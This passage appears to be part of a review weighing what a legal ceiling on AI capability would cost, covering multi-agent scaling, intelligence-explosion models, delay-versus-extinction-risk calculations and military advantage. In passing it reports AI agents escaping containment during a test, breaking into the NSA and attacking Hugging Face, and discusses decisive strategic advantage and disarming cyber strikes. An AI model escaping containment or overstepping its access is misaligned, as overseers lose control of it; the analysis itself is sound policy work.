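Wang and colleagues compared the small teams with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, on eight tasks. With a budget equal to the price of five GPT-5.6 Sol agents, the teams won on four. GPT-5.6 Sol started with higher scores, but its results varied little between attempts, so running it repeatedly improved its results less.

Running many copies of a model has helped less when the attempts are harder to score. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a tournament in which models forecast how business ventures would fare. Running each of four cheaper models ten times and combining the results slightly raised the correlation between forecasts and outcomes for three of them, for example from 0.51 to 0.55. For the fourth, it fell from 0.46 to 0.30, so the average correlation hardly changed. The study recommends spending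 money on a more capable model instead.

This is probably because copies make the same mistakes. If four fifths of the variance in a model's errors is common to every run, averaging a million runs removes only the other fifth. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) reaches a similar result in a theoretical model, where parallel attempts are the better use of a fixed budget only if they don't fail together too often. A million copies of one scientist would lack the variety of teachers and blind spots found among a million human scientists, though a company could mix several models.

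Copies of the same AI sometimes fail in different enough ways that running several can help. In *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (2025), the best-performing agent attempted the same projects three times. All three attempts met the same 796 requirements, but another 526 were met by only one attempt. Combining the attempts would still require working out which parts of each to keep.

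Claims that groups of agents outperform single agents often rest on an unfair comparison, because the group uses far more computing power. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) reviewed nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a group beat one quick answer from a single agent. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single agent could also answer several times. In one of these studies, accuracy was 67% for a single answer, 71.5% for a debate among five agents, and almost 75% for a simple vote among five independent answers.

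The agents in those debates mostly had the same information, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that discussion cannot add evidence when every agent already has the same evidence. The debate results are therefore compatible with the success of Wang and colleagues' teams, whose agents ran their own experiments for hours and had new findings to share, as researchers do. Even so, cooperation isn't always the best use of a budget. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) reports that many independent attempts at competitive programming problems beat an agent that kept revising its own work.

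The widest comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design with a fixed computing budget. Teams did up to 81% better than a single agent at financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, but up to 70% worse at planning a sequence of steps in a game. Adding agents tended to worsen results once a single agent could complete about 45% of a task. This threshold is approximate, because the paper's formula explains only a little over a third of the variation in results. Using more capable models improved average results under every team design.

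All these experiments compare models that are fairly close in ability. The gap between a human-level agent and a superintelligence could be much wider, and nobody can yet test whether more copies would close it. Limiting the quality of AI but not the number of copies would probably preserve most of the gains in work that companies can divide up and check easily, such as writing software with good tests. The loss could be much larger where checking is expensive. A million agents could each propose a different protein to target in Alzheimer's disease, but at $60 million for each Phase II trial, the round figure used earlier, testing just a thousand would cost $60 billion, so better judgement about which ten to test would be worth more than another million proposals.

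## How much of the value depends on automating AI research

AI can create value when companies use it throughout the economy, to draft contracts, run warehouses or look for drugs, and when AI developers use it to build better AI. The same agent could do either job, but a law could ban the second use and still allow the first. ControlAI's draft bill contains a separate offence that would do this, and the speed limit that Amodei proposed in November has a similar purpose. The more of AI's value depends on using it to build better AI, the more value such a law would sacrifice.

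### The argument for broad automation

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect most of AI's value to come from automating ordinary work. Their Epoch AI article, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), starts with the contribution of research and development (R&D) to American growth. Between 1988 and 2022, labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year. Total factor productivity accounted for 0.8 percentage points of this, and they credit R&D with half of that, or about a fifth of the growth in labour productivity. About half of the growth came from giving each worker more equipment, and the rest from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

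They then compare what AI could add to each input. When labour increases by 1%, output rises by about 0.6%. They think the figure for R&D is probably about a fifth as large. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for R&D, so they conclude that automating labour in general would create far more value.

Research may also be hard to automate. Erdil and Barnett judged that an AI system with only abstract reasoning could do six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do. It could do just one of the five most important, because the others include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They argue that by the time AI can do a scientist's whole job, it will be able to do most other jobs too.

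The economists Trammell and Korinek reach a compatible conclusion in a review of growth models. Growth would rise dramatically if machines did all production work, including making more machines. Automating R&D would speed up that rise but might not be enough on its own to cause it.

The historical share of one fifth probably understates research's contribution, because firms buy more equipment partly when new technology makes it worth buying. In a standard growth model where capital earns 35% of income, R&D that adds 0.4 points a year to total factor productivity eventually adds 0.4 ÷ 0.65, or about 0.6 points, to labour productivity growth. This is nearly a third of total labour productivity growth.

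Erdil and Barnett's own figures also imply that scarce agents would raise output more in research than in ordinary jobs. If a country had enough agents to add 5% to its workforce, using them in ordinary jobs would raise output by about 3%. Using them in R&D would double the research workforce and eventually raise output by up to 9%. With as many agents as workers, the gain would be larger in ordinary jobs, at 52% compared with at most 44% in research. Companies might put even scarce agents into ordinary jobs, because a firm captures only part of the benefit of its research.

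These figures cover all kinds of R&D. A ban on automated AI research would still let AI agents design drugs and batteries. Even someone who expects most of AI's value to come from science could therefore support such a law without giving up most of that value, unless AI research is worth far more than other research.

### Why AI research could be different

The share of past growth that came from R&D is a poor guide to what automated AI research could contribute. While a better battery improves products such as cars and phones, a better AI model improves work on every task people give it, which can include designing batteries and developing its own successor.

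AI research might also be automated early. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply to Erdil and Barnett on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives several reasons. AI researchers earn so much that replacing them would be profitable even if the first agents were expensive to run. Few regulations require a person to do the work, and the companies that would automate it know it better than anyone. Mistakes also do less harm than in surgery, since a laboratory that tests 20 ideas can profit from one brilliant idea and discard the rest.

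According to the reply, broad automation may still add more to economic growth. One commenter objects to measuring value by growth at all, arguing that a cure for cancer would be worth far more to humanity than its economic value.

### When AI progress feeds itself

AI progress can keep accelerating without more chips or staff only if each doubling of research effort more than doubles the research capacity that AI supplies. At a laboratory where AI does all the research, the next doubling comes sooner if doubling the effort leads to software that gets 2.6 times as much research out of the same chips. If the software gets only 1.6 times as much, the next doubling takes longer and progress slows.

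Researchers summarise this with a number r, where doubling the effort multiplies the capacity by 2^r. In the two examples, r is about 1.4 and 0.7, on either side of the dividing line of 1. Tadepalli applies the same test separately to two returns, one for the range of tasks AI can do and one for its efficiency.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the feedback could be strong enough to sustain accelerating progress. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that software alone could do this at about 50%, compared with about 65% for better chip designs and about 80% for building more chip factories. These figures are subjective estimates. The two hardware loops would also be slower, since factories take years to build.

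Erdil and Barnett likewise consider a software explosion about as likely as not if research needs only researchers. They think it unlikely in practice, because researchers also need chips to run experiments. If thinking can replace experiments only as easily as machines replace workers in American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution is about 0.7, the acceleration would stop before AI software became ten times as efficient.

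*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* answers that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient too. This reply works only if researchers can still learn enough from small experiments. If they must test ideas on models close in size to the largest ones, they will use each efficiency gain to train larger models, and their experiments will grow just as fast. Nobody has published enough data to show which is true.

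### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the most prominent recent estimate, which is that AI progress could become ten times as fast within about 1.5 years of full automation, provided that returns to research hold up and nothing else slows it. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

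As in Tadepalli's model, progress is proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ, where A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. After full automation, E grows in proportion to A, because better software supplies more research labour. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and r equals λ ÷ β. Averaging earlier estimates for three fields of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of A raises its growth rate by 31%. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, as it does today, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, which take about 17 months, the growth rate is more than ten times what it was at the start.

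Less than two months later, the same formula reaches infinity. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that r must eventually fall below one, and nobody knows how much progress would happen before then.

Their value for λ is also surprisingly high. It means doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, whereas growth models usually keep λ at one or below, so that doubling researchers at most doubles progress. Whether an explosion happens depends on the ratio of λ to β, so a lower λ need not prevent one, but it would slow it down. The table repeats the calculation with r held fixed.

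| λ | β | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 23 months |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 44 months |

The value of r is also uncertain. The central estimates for the three fields run from 1.2 to 1.9, but in two of them the 90% range extends below one. The estimates may be too high, because they come from years when developers were rapidly adding chips, and some of the progress attributed to software may have needed that hardware. They could also be too low, because most such estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training.

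Training time also limits how fast AI can improve. The philosopher Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that progress can approach infinity only if the time each round of improvement takes shrinks towards zero. The largest training runs can now take three months or more. If every new generation of AI needed a run that long, there could be at most four generations a year, however large the improvement in each. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained.

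Ord also points out that recent models of this kind often describe an explosion in efficiency rather than intelligence. In these models, the same chips do the work of more and more researchers, but the researchers don't get any smarter.

### Whether the feedback is already strong enough

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tested the condition against what is known about current systems. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark tests into a single score. Progress sustains itself if

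return to research × gain in research effort per point × gain in points from better algorithms > 1

Cunningham and colleagues set the first term at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the last term at 6.5, so the middle term must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index, which is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

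The observed gain in engineers' speed is about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. Anthropic's engineers have since reported working four times as fast with Claude. A gain of 9% per point compounds to fourfold over 16 points, while 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that AI progress is not yet sustaining itself.

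The gap between the observed 9% and the threshold is smaller than it looks. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect of each point has probably been growing. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, the effect would be 19% per point, well above the threshold. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year instead of three, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the observed 9%. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

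Companies could settle much of this by publishing how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI systems that do research, and how quickly their algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on spending on such systems. Anthropic does publish a measure of automation. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of its R&D that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This share doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If AI can do only that 26% of research tasks, Tadepalli's formula limits research output to about 2.2 times what the staff could produce alone, however many agents Anthropic runs.

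### From faster AI research to faster growth

AI could become much better at AI research without becoming equally useful elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad abilities, which are useful for valuable work in the economy. AI needs only the narrow abilities to help build better AI. Developers can quickly check whether a new algorithm runs faster, so AI might improve quickly at coding and mathematics but slowly at managing a hospital.

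Even the narrow acceleration could be brief. Suppose that training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of compute. If AI nearly eliminates the compute needed for one but cannot improve the other, the total falls by almost half and then stops falling.

If the improvements do spread, the economy adds a second kind of feedback, because higher output pays for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models both kinds together. In its simulation, fully automating software research and automating only 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. As in Jones and Tonetti's model, "infinite" means too fast for the equations to describe.

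They find that tasks that resist automation do not prevent this, as long as AI takes over the other tasks fast enough. The simulation is therefore evidence that automated AI research could transform the economy if its results spread quickly, but it gives little reason to expect them to spread quickly.

### What would be lost if only this route were closed

A ban on automated AI research would still let human-level agents do every other kind of work. If Erdil and Barnett are right, that would preserve most of the value these agents could create. The loss would come mainly from slower AI progress, and its size depends on how much automated research would have sped that progress up.

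Under the assumptions of Chan and colleagues, fully automated research achieves in 17 months what would take about 40 months at today's pace. After those 17 months, a ban on automating research would have left AI about two years behind. The gap would then widen quickly, and they think an intelligence explosion could bring benefits such as medical cures forward by years or decades. They say the current pace of progress would eventually help deliver these benefits too, so a ban would mostly delay them. If the law also forbade superhuman AI, it would block progress beyond that limit with or without the research ban, which would only delay reaching the limit.

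Permitted AI would also get cheaper more slowly. If a ban reduced the yearly gain in AI's research efficiency from Tadepalli's 2.5-fold to 1.6-fold, and other work followed the same pattern, an agent would cost about nine times as much after five years as it would without the ban. A law firm would hardly notice paying 90 cents an hour instead of ten, because a lawyer's time costs far more, but the difference would matter to a company that wanted to run a million agents on one problem. In RAND's simulations, growth depends most on how many agents each unit of hardware supports.

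In some cases, a ban on automating AI research would sacrifice no value. It would not delay the drug rentosertib, whose progress now depends on a clinical trial in patients. We would also lose nothing while AI remained unable to do most AI research. If AI became able to do most of it, but the feedback from AI improving AI soon faded, the ban would prevent only a temporary speedup in AI progress.

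The wording of the ban also matters, because AI already helps its developers work faster. The British draft would keep much of that speed-up by allowing AI to assist under human approval, though if RAND's doubtful 90% threshold is right, partial automation brings only a fraction of the gains. A ban on any use of AI in AI research would end the existing speed-up immediately, even if an intelligence explosion was never possible.

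## What a temporary ceiling costs, and how delay is weighed against risk

A temporary legal ceiling on AI delays its benefits rather than preventing them. A late cure still helps everyone who falls ill after it arrives, so the lasting harm is mainly to people who die waiting for it.

### Two years of delay, counted in lives

A simple formula estimates that loss:

extra deaths = deaths per year × chance that superintelligence would have arrived and been safe × extra share of deaths it would have prevented × years of delay

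*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts deaths worldwide at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. The other inputs here are invented. Suppose that, without the ceiling, superintelligence would have a 50% chance of arriving and being safe, in which case it would prevent 50% of each year's deaths. If AI allowed under the ceiling would prevent 20% anyway, the ceiling delays only the other 30%. A two-year delay would then lead to 62 million × 0.5 × 0.3 × 2, or about 19 million, expected additional deaths.

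The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Lives lost at low value | Lives lost at high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per year | 55 million | 62 million | 70 million | 17 million | 21 million |
| Chance of safe arrival | 10% | 50% | 90% | 4 million | 33 million |
| Extra share of deaths prevented | 2% | 30% | 80% | 1 million | 50 million |
| Delay | 6 months | 2 years | 10 years | 5 million | 93 million |

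Doubling any input doubles the result, so the inputs with the widest range matter most. In principle, legislators choose the length of the delay. Among the other inputs, the extra share of deaths prevented is the most uncertain, because nobody knows which cures need superhuman AI. If lawful AI could prevent 45% of deaths instead of 20%, the loss would fall from 19 million lives to 3 million.

The world has a little over 8 billion people, so each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. In the central case, a two-year delay therefore saves lives overall if it cuts that risk by more than about a quarter of a percentage point. With the other three inputs at their high values, the delay would have to cut the risk by about 1.3 points.

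This comparison leaves out lost income. RAND's median estimate of that loss was 60% of a year's GDP for each year of delay, which is probably too high. The comparison also counts every death equally, although a cure might give one patient 50 more years of life and another only one year.

### Faster growth against the risk of extinction

Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), AI raises growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a small chance of killing everyone. People should keep using it until

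value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk of extinction

Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. If the risk is 2% a year, using AI is worthwhile only while people value a year of life at less than five times their consumption. Americans already value it at more than that, so they should never switch the AI on. If the risk is 1%, the cutoff is ten times consumption, and they should use AI until they are rich enough to reach it.

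How long people should use AI before stopping depends on their risk aversion, which Jones measures with the same γ as RAND's study (higher means more cautious). If γ is 1, they should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction.

Jones then considers a single gamble, in which AI either kills everyone at once or brings lasting benefits. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live 100 years on average.

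| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and lifespans of 200 years | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and lifespans of 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2, the wellbeing a person gets from a year of life is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's. It is 6 today and can never exceed 7, and ordinary growth would eventually provide most of that increase anyway. Infinite consumption therefore justifies a risk of only 7.1%. Extra years of life don't lose their value in this way, because each one adds another six or seven points. Even after Jones discounts later years, doubling the lifespan justifies a risk of about 25% by itself.

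These limits are too high for judging a ceiling, because Jones compares AI with no AI. Suppose the AI allowed under the ceiling raised growth to 5% and cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.75%. With γ at 2, the extinction risk worth accepting for infinite consumption and a death rate of 0.5% would fall from 30% to about 17%. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is worse should accept less risk.

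In his model, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk for infinite consumption from 7% to 3% if γ is 2 and lifespans stay the same. If lifespans double, it raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because all future generations would live longer too. The second result assumes that people who refuse the gamble never get longer lives, but under a temporary ceiling most future generations would get them anyway.

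### How much to spend on making AI safer

The March 2025 draft of Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), starts from the COVID pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

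In Jones's main example, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction at the end of a decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones calculates that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, even if it ignores future generations. Across ten million simulations with different inputs, the best amount averages 8.1% of GDP. In a third of them it is zero, because the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it.

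These shares look too high. In the main example, ten years of spending adds up to about 1.6 years of GDP, or $134,000 per person, and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $33,000. The draft seems to include the risk reduction from ten years of spending but the cost of only one year. With the full cost included and Jones's other inputs unchanged, the best amount to spend on a 1% risk is zero. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year would be right for a 10% risk, and about 8% for a 5% risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimates of existential risk were 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Anyone who accepts those estimates still has reason to spend a great deal.

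### How long to wait

Jones's first paper leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that option. In most of the cases Houlden tried, a six-month pause that cut the yearly risk of extinction from AI from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9% did more harm than good, because it also delayed growth. But in the best case, the pause raised the value of the future by 3.27%.

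Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause and often found that it was zero. In August 2025 Houlden added a correction saying that the code had found local optima, which are better than slight variations on them but not necessarily the best overall. With the corrected code, pausing is worthwhile for some additional inputs. The post still shows the original table, so its zeros are unreliable.

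Bostrom's paper considers only the interests of people now alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. With safe superintelligence, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies an average of 1,400 more years. If the chance that superintelligence kills everyone is *x*, building it lengthens the average life when

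(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below 97%. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years, and it falls to 33% if superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average life. The calculation also compares building superintelligence now with never building it.

Bostrom therefore asks how long people should wait if research keeps reducing the risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the following best delays, without discounting the future.

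| Share of remaining risk that research removes each year | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of research saves more people than die during that year. Launching early is therefore better if research is very slow, because waiting gains little, while very fast research soon makes further waiting unnecessary.

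But Bostrom's model greatly overstates how many people die during a short delay. To give people an average of 40 more years, he assumes that 2.5% of them die every year from the start. That would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the number implied by his own figure of 170,000 a day. The actual death rate is about 0.75%, because most people alive today are far from old age. If the initial risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of it each year, using the actual rate in his formula raises the best delay from eight months to about 11 years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, since the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but many of the delays in the table are much too short.

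In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once developers have a finished system to study. He assumes it then removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. If such a system is five years away and the initial risk is 50%, the best pause once it exists is 1.3 years. He advises developers to reach the capability quickly and then pause before using it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This result supports a short pause late in development much more than a ceiling imposed years earlier. Such a pause also requires developers to keep the finished system contained while they study it, and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test of this kind.

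A longer ceiling would be easier to justify if the AI still allowed under it saved lives in the meantime. When Bostrom assumes that the death rate falls to that of healthy 20-year-olds once the system is finished, the best pause in the same example grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years. He thinks such a drop is unlikely to come quickly because new treatments need long trials.

### Future generations and whether waiting helps

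Bostrom leaves future generations out of these calculations, and including them could reverse the result. He notes that his 2003 work showed even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. For example, if humanity could otherwise flourish for a million years, a two-year delay loses two millionths of that future. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.0002 percentage points would make up for that loss.

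A LessWrong reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that even people alive today want more than extra years for themselves, such as happy lives for their children. Bostrom replied that he would defend his focus on existing people only as one part of a fuller view, not as the correct view all things considered.

Other dangers limit how long humanity should wait, even if we care mainly about the distant future. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), the best time to launch is when another year of research would raise the chance of success by no more than the yearly risk of some other catastrophe. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, adds that safe superintelligence could protect people from other threats, such as engineered diseases.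 On that view, delay tends to reduce the total risk only if AI is more dangerous than the other threats combined.

All of these arguments for waiting assume that researchers use the time to make AI safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows that if safety research achieves nothing, a pause only adds to the total risk, because existing AI systems remain dangerous during it. To illustrate with invented numbers, if existing systems had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each month, a two-year pause would add about 2.4 percentage points of risk. If research halved the monthly danger every year, the pause would add only about 1.3 points, and the research would also make later systems safer.

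A pause could also make the eventual launch more dangerous. Bostrom warns that development might move to military projects or less cooperative countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI would advance suddenly when it ended. Nobody has measured how large these effects would be, or how much two years of research would improve safety.

A temporary ceiling might also become permanent, since politicians could find a reason to extend it each time it was due to end. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a two-year ceiling lasts 40 years. The expected delay is then 5.8 years, and the expected loss in the central example rises from 19 million lives to 54 million. To save lives overall, the ceiling would have to cut the risk of extinction by about two thirds of a percentage point, instead of a quarter of a point.

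## Military advantage as value given up under a ceiling

Another reason for governments to fear delay is that a rival might keep building AI while they hold back, reach superintelligence first, and use it to overpower them. A ceiling that everyone obeyed would remove that danger, but each country would give up its own chance of coming first.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Nick Bostrom calls the most extreme lead a decisive strategic advantage. By his definition, quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the holder's advantages must be "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that meeting this standard depends on what everyone else has, so a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may be much harder than destruction,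 because the dominant power has to be safe from existing and future attacks.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligence would meet this standard. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he imagines billions of automated scientists fitting a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, when a US-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq technologically. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in, but it lost more than 3,000 tanks while the coalition lost 31. If military technology advanced ten years in every calendar year, a lead of two or three years would create an equally large gap.

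Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) start from a similar premise in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They distinguish superiority in conflicts that stay below the nuclear threshold from a "strategic monopoly", which no rival could challenge. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win the race, but they expect rivals to sabotage any project that came close to such a monopoly.

The Gulf War is better evidence that military advantage wins battles than that it allows domination. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and its government survived the defeat. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* notes that even revolutionary weapons would leave in place several of the constraints that stop powerful states from turning military strength into the political results they want.

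### Cyberattack

Cyberattack is probably the fastest route to a military advantage, because it doesn't require building factories first. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, his 2025 testimony to the US Senate for RAND, Jim Mitre imagines a model that does the work of a million programmers, all as good as the top 1% of people. It might find enough flaws in an enemy's defences to make possible a "splendid first cyber strike", which Mitre describes as one that would completely disable the enemy's ability to retaliate by cyberattack. The enemy could still retaliate with missiles, unless the attack also reached the networks that control them.

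Mitre's million programmers are human-level agents, so a ceiling at superhuman ability might permit this weapon. Aguirre's limit on autonomy would forbid it if the agents worked unsupervised. ControlAI's draft British bill would also restrict it, because cyberattack is one of the bill's precursor skills.

Some of this military value already exists. Mythos reportedly broke into the National Security Agency, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Neither system is clearly superhuman across most cognitive work, so a ceiling that banned only superintelligence would let a country keep this capability.

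Breaking into a network does not by itself win a war, because the attacker still has to find the machines that matter, stay hidden and disrupt them at the right moment. Defenders can use the same AI to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report (Burdette et al., 2026), recommends that the American military use AI to make its networks more resilient, deceive opponents and field larger forces. None of these uses obviously needs superintelligence.

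### New weapons and nuclear retaliation

Most other weapons have to be manufactured. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) cites construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip plant and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. Robots might build faster, but they would have to be built first.

Slow manufacturing does not by itself shrink a lead. If two countries both need four years to turn a design into a working weapon, the one that is two years ahead in design will still have the weapon two years earlier. But those four years give the other country time to notice the weapon, copy it, prepare a defence or threaten war.

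Nuclear retaliation is a harder obstacle. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome it with sensors that find the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones that sabotage launchers, and thousands of interceptors for every missile that survives. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, agrees that a large AI lead could let one power disarm another without suffering devastating retaliation.

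The security researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubt that AI would make a nuclear first strike safe from retaliation. In their interview with Luisa Rodriguez, they argue that even a strike that was 95% effective would leave the attacker at risk. If the victim had 400 warheads, 20 would survive, and even if missile defences had an independent 99% chance of stopping each one, there would be an 18% chance that at least one got through. No leader could rehearse such an attack against the real enemy beforehand. AI also cannot destroy a command bunker through 700 metres of rock, but it might disrupt the digital networks that connect leaders to their weapons, which Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider the most plausible way to prevent retaliation.

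*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* also recounts that the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to conquer the world, partly for ethical and political reasons. This precedent is only mildly reassuring, because the American arsenal was small then and a disarming strike with superintelligence might look much less damaging to the attacker.

Much depends on how suddenly the lead appears. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* observes that technology has so far advanced slowly enough for states to protect their ability to retaliate. A country that saw the danger coming could add warheads, decoys and mobile launchers, none of which requires advanced AI. It could also prepare to launch as soon as it detected an attack, which would make accidental war more likely. These measures would work well against a lead that grew over a decade, but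 might come too late if it grew in months.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country could also become dominant by growing faster than everyone else. Normally, two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. Forethought's article considers what would happen if reinvestment in AI workers made growth accelerate as an economy got larger. It uses the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

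where Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is time in years and k sets the strength of the feedback. As an invented example, take two separate economies of size 60 and 40, with k at 0.001. They start out growing by 6% and 4% a year.

| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 2.3 |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 6 |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 13.5 |

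Trade weakens this argument, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest, and the United States and its allies together already have that.

The leader's advantage weakens further when others copy its technology. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Forethought expects American AI companies to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's workers and factories are there. For example, an AI system might teach a German factory to build advanced robots, and those robots would then be in Germany. The article tentatively concludes that the leader could outgrow the world only with a determined effort to stop its technology from spreading. A reader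 on LessWrong objects that leaks and spying happen at human speed, so rivals' spies would not work 100 times faster if the leader advanced at 100 times the normal pace. But Aschenbrenner warns that spies could steal the AI model itself, and that the thief could then begin its own intelligence explosion.

Sytsma simulated 4,000 rivalries between two economies to test whether an early lead would last. The leader began with an advantage lasting between three months and two years, and the model then tracked the gaps in technology, AI use and hardware. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in about half of the runs, while the gap tended to close in about a fifth.

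These shares depend on how widely Sytsma varied each input, so they are not probabilities. In 96% of the runs with a hundredfold gap, a lead in AI technology directly caused a bigger lead. He set the upper limit for this effect by assuming that half of software progress matters to the wider economy and that a quarter of the resulting speed-up is unavailable to the follower. He does not describe either figure as an estimate from data.

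Sytsma also stresses that economic dominance doesn't imply the power to coerce. The American economy is already hundreds of times larger than North Korea's, yet the United States has not been able to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons.

### Sabotage before the lead is decisive

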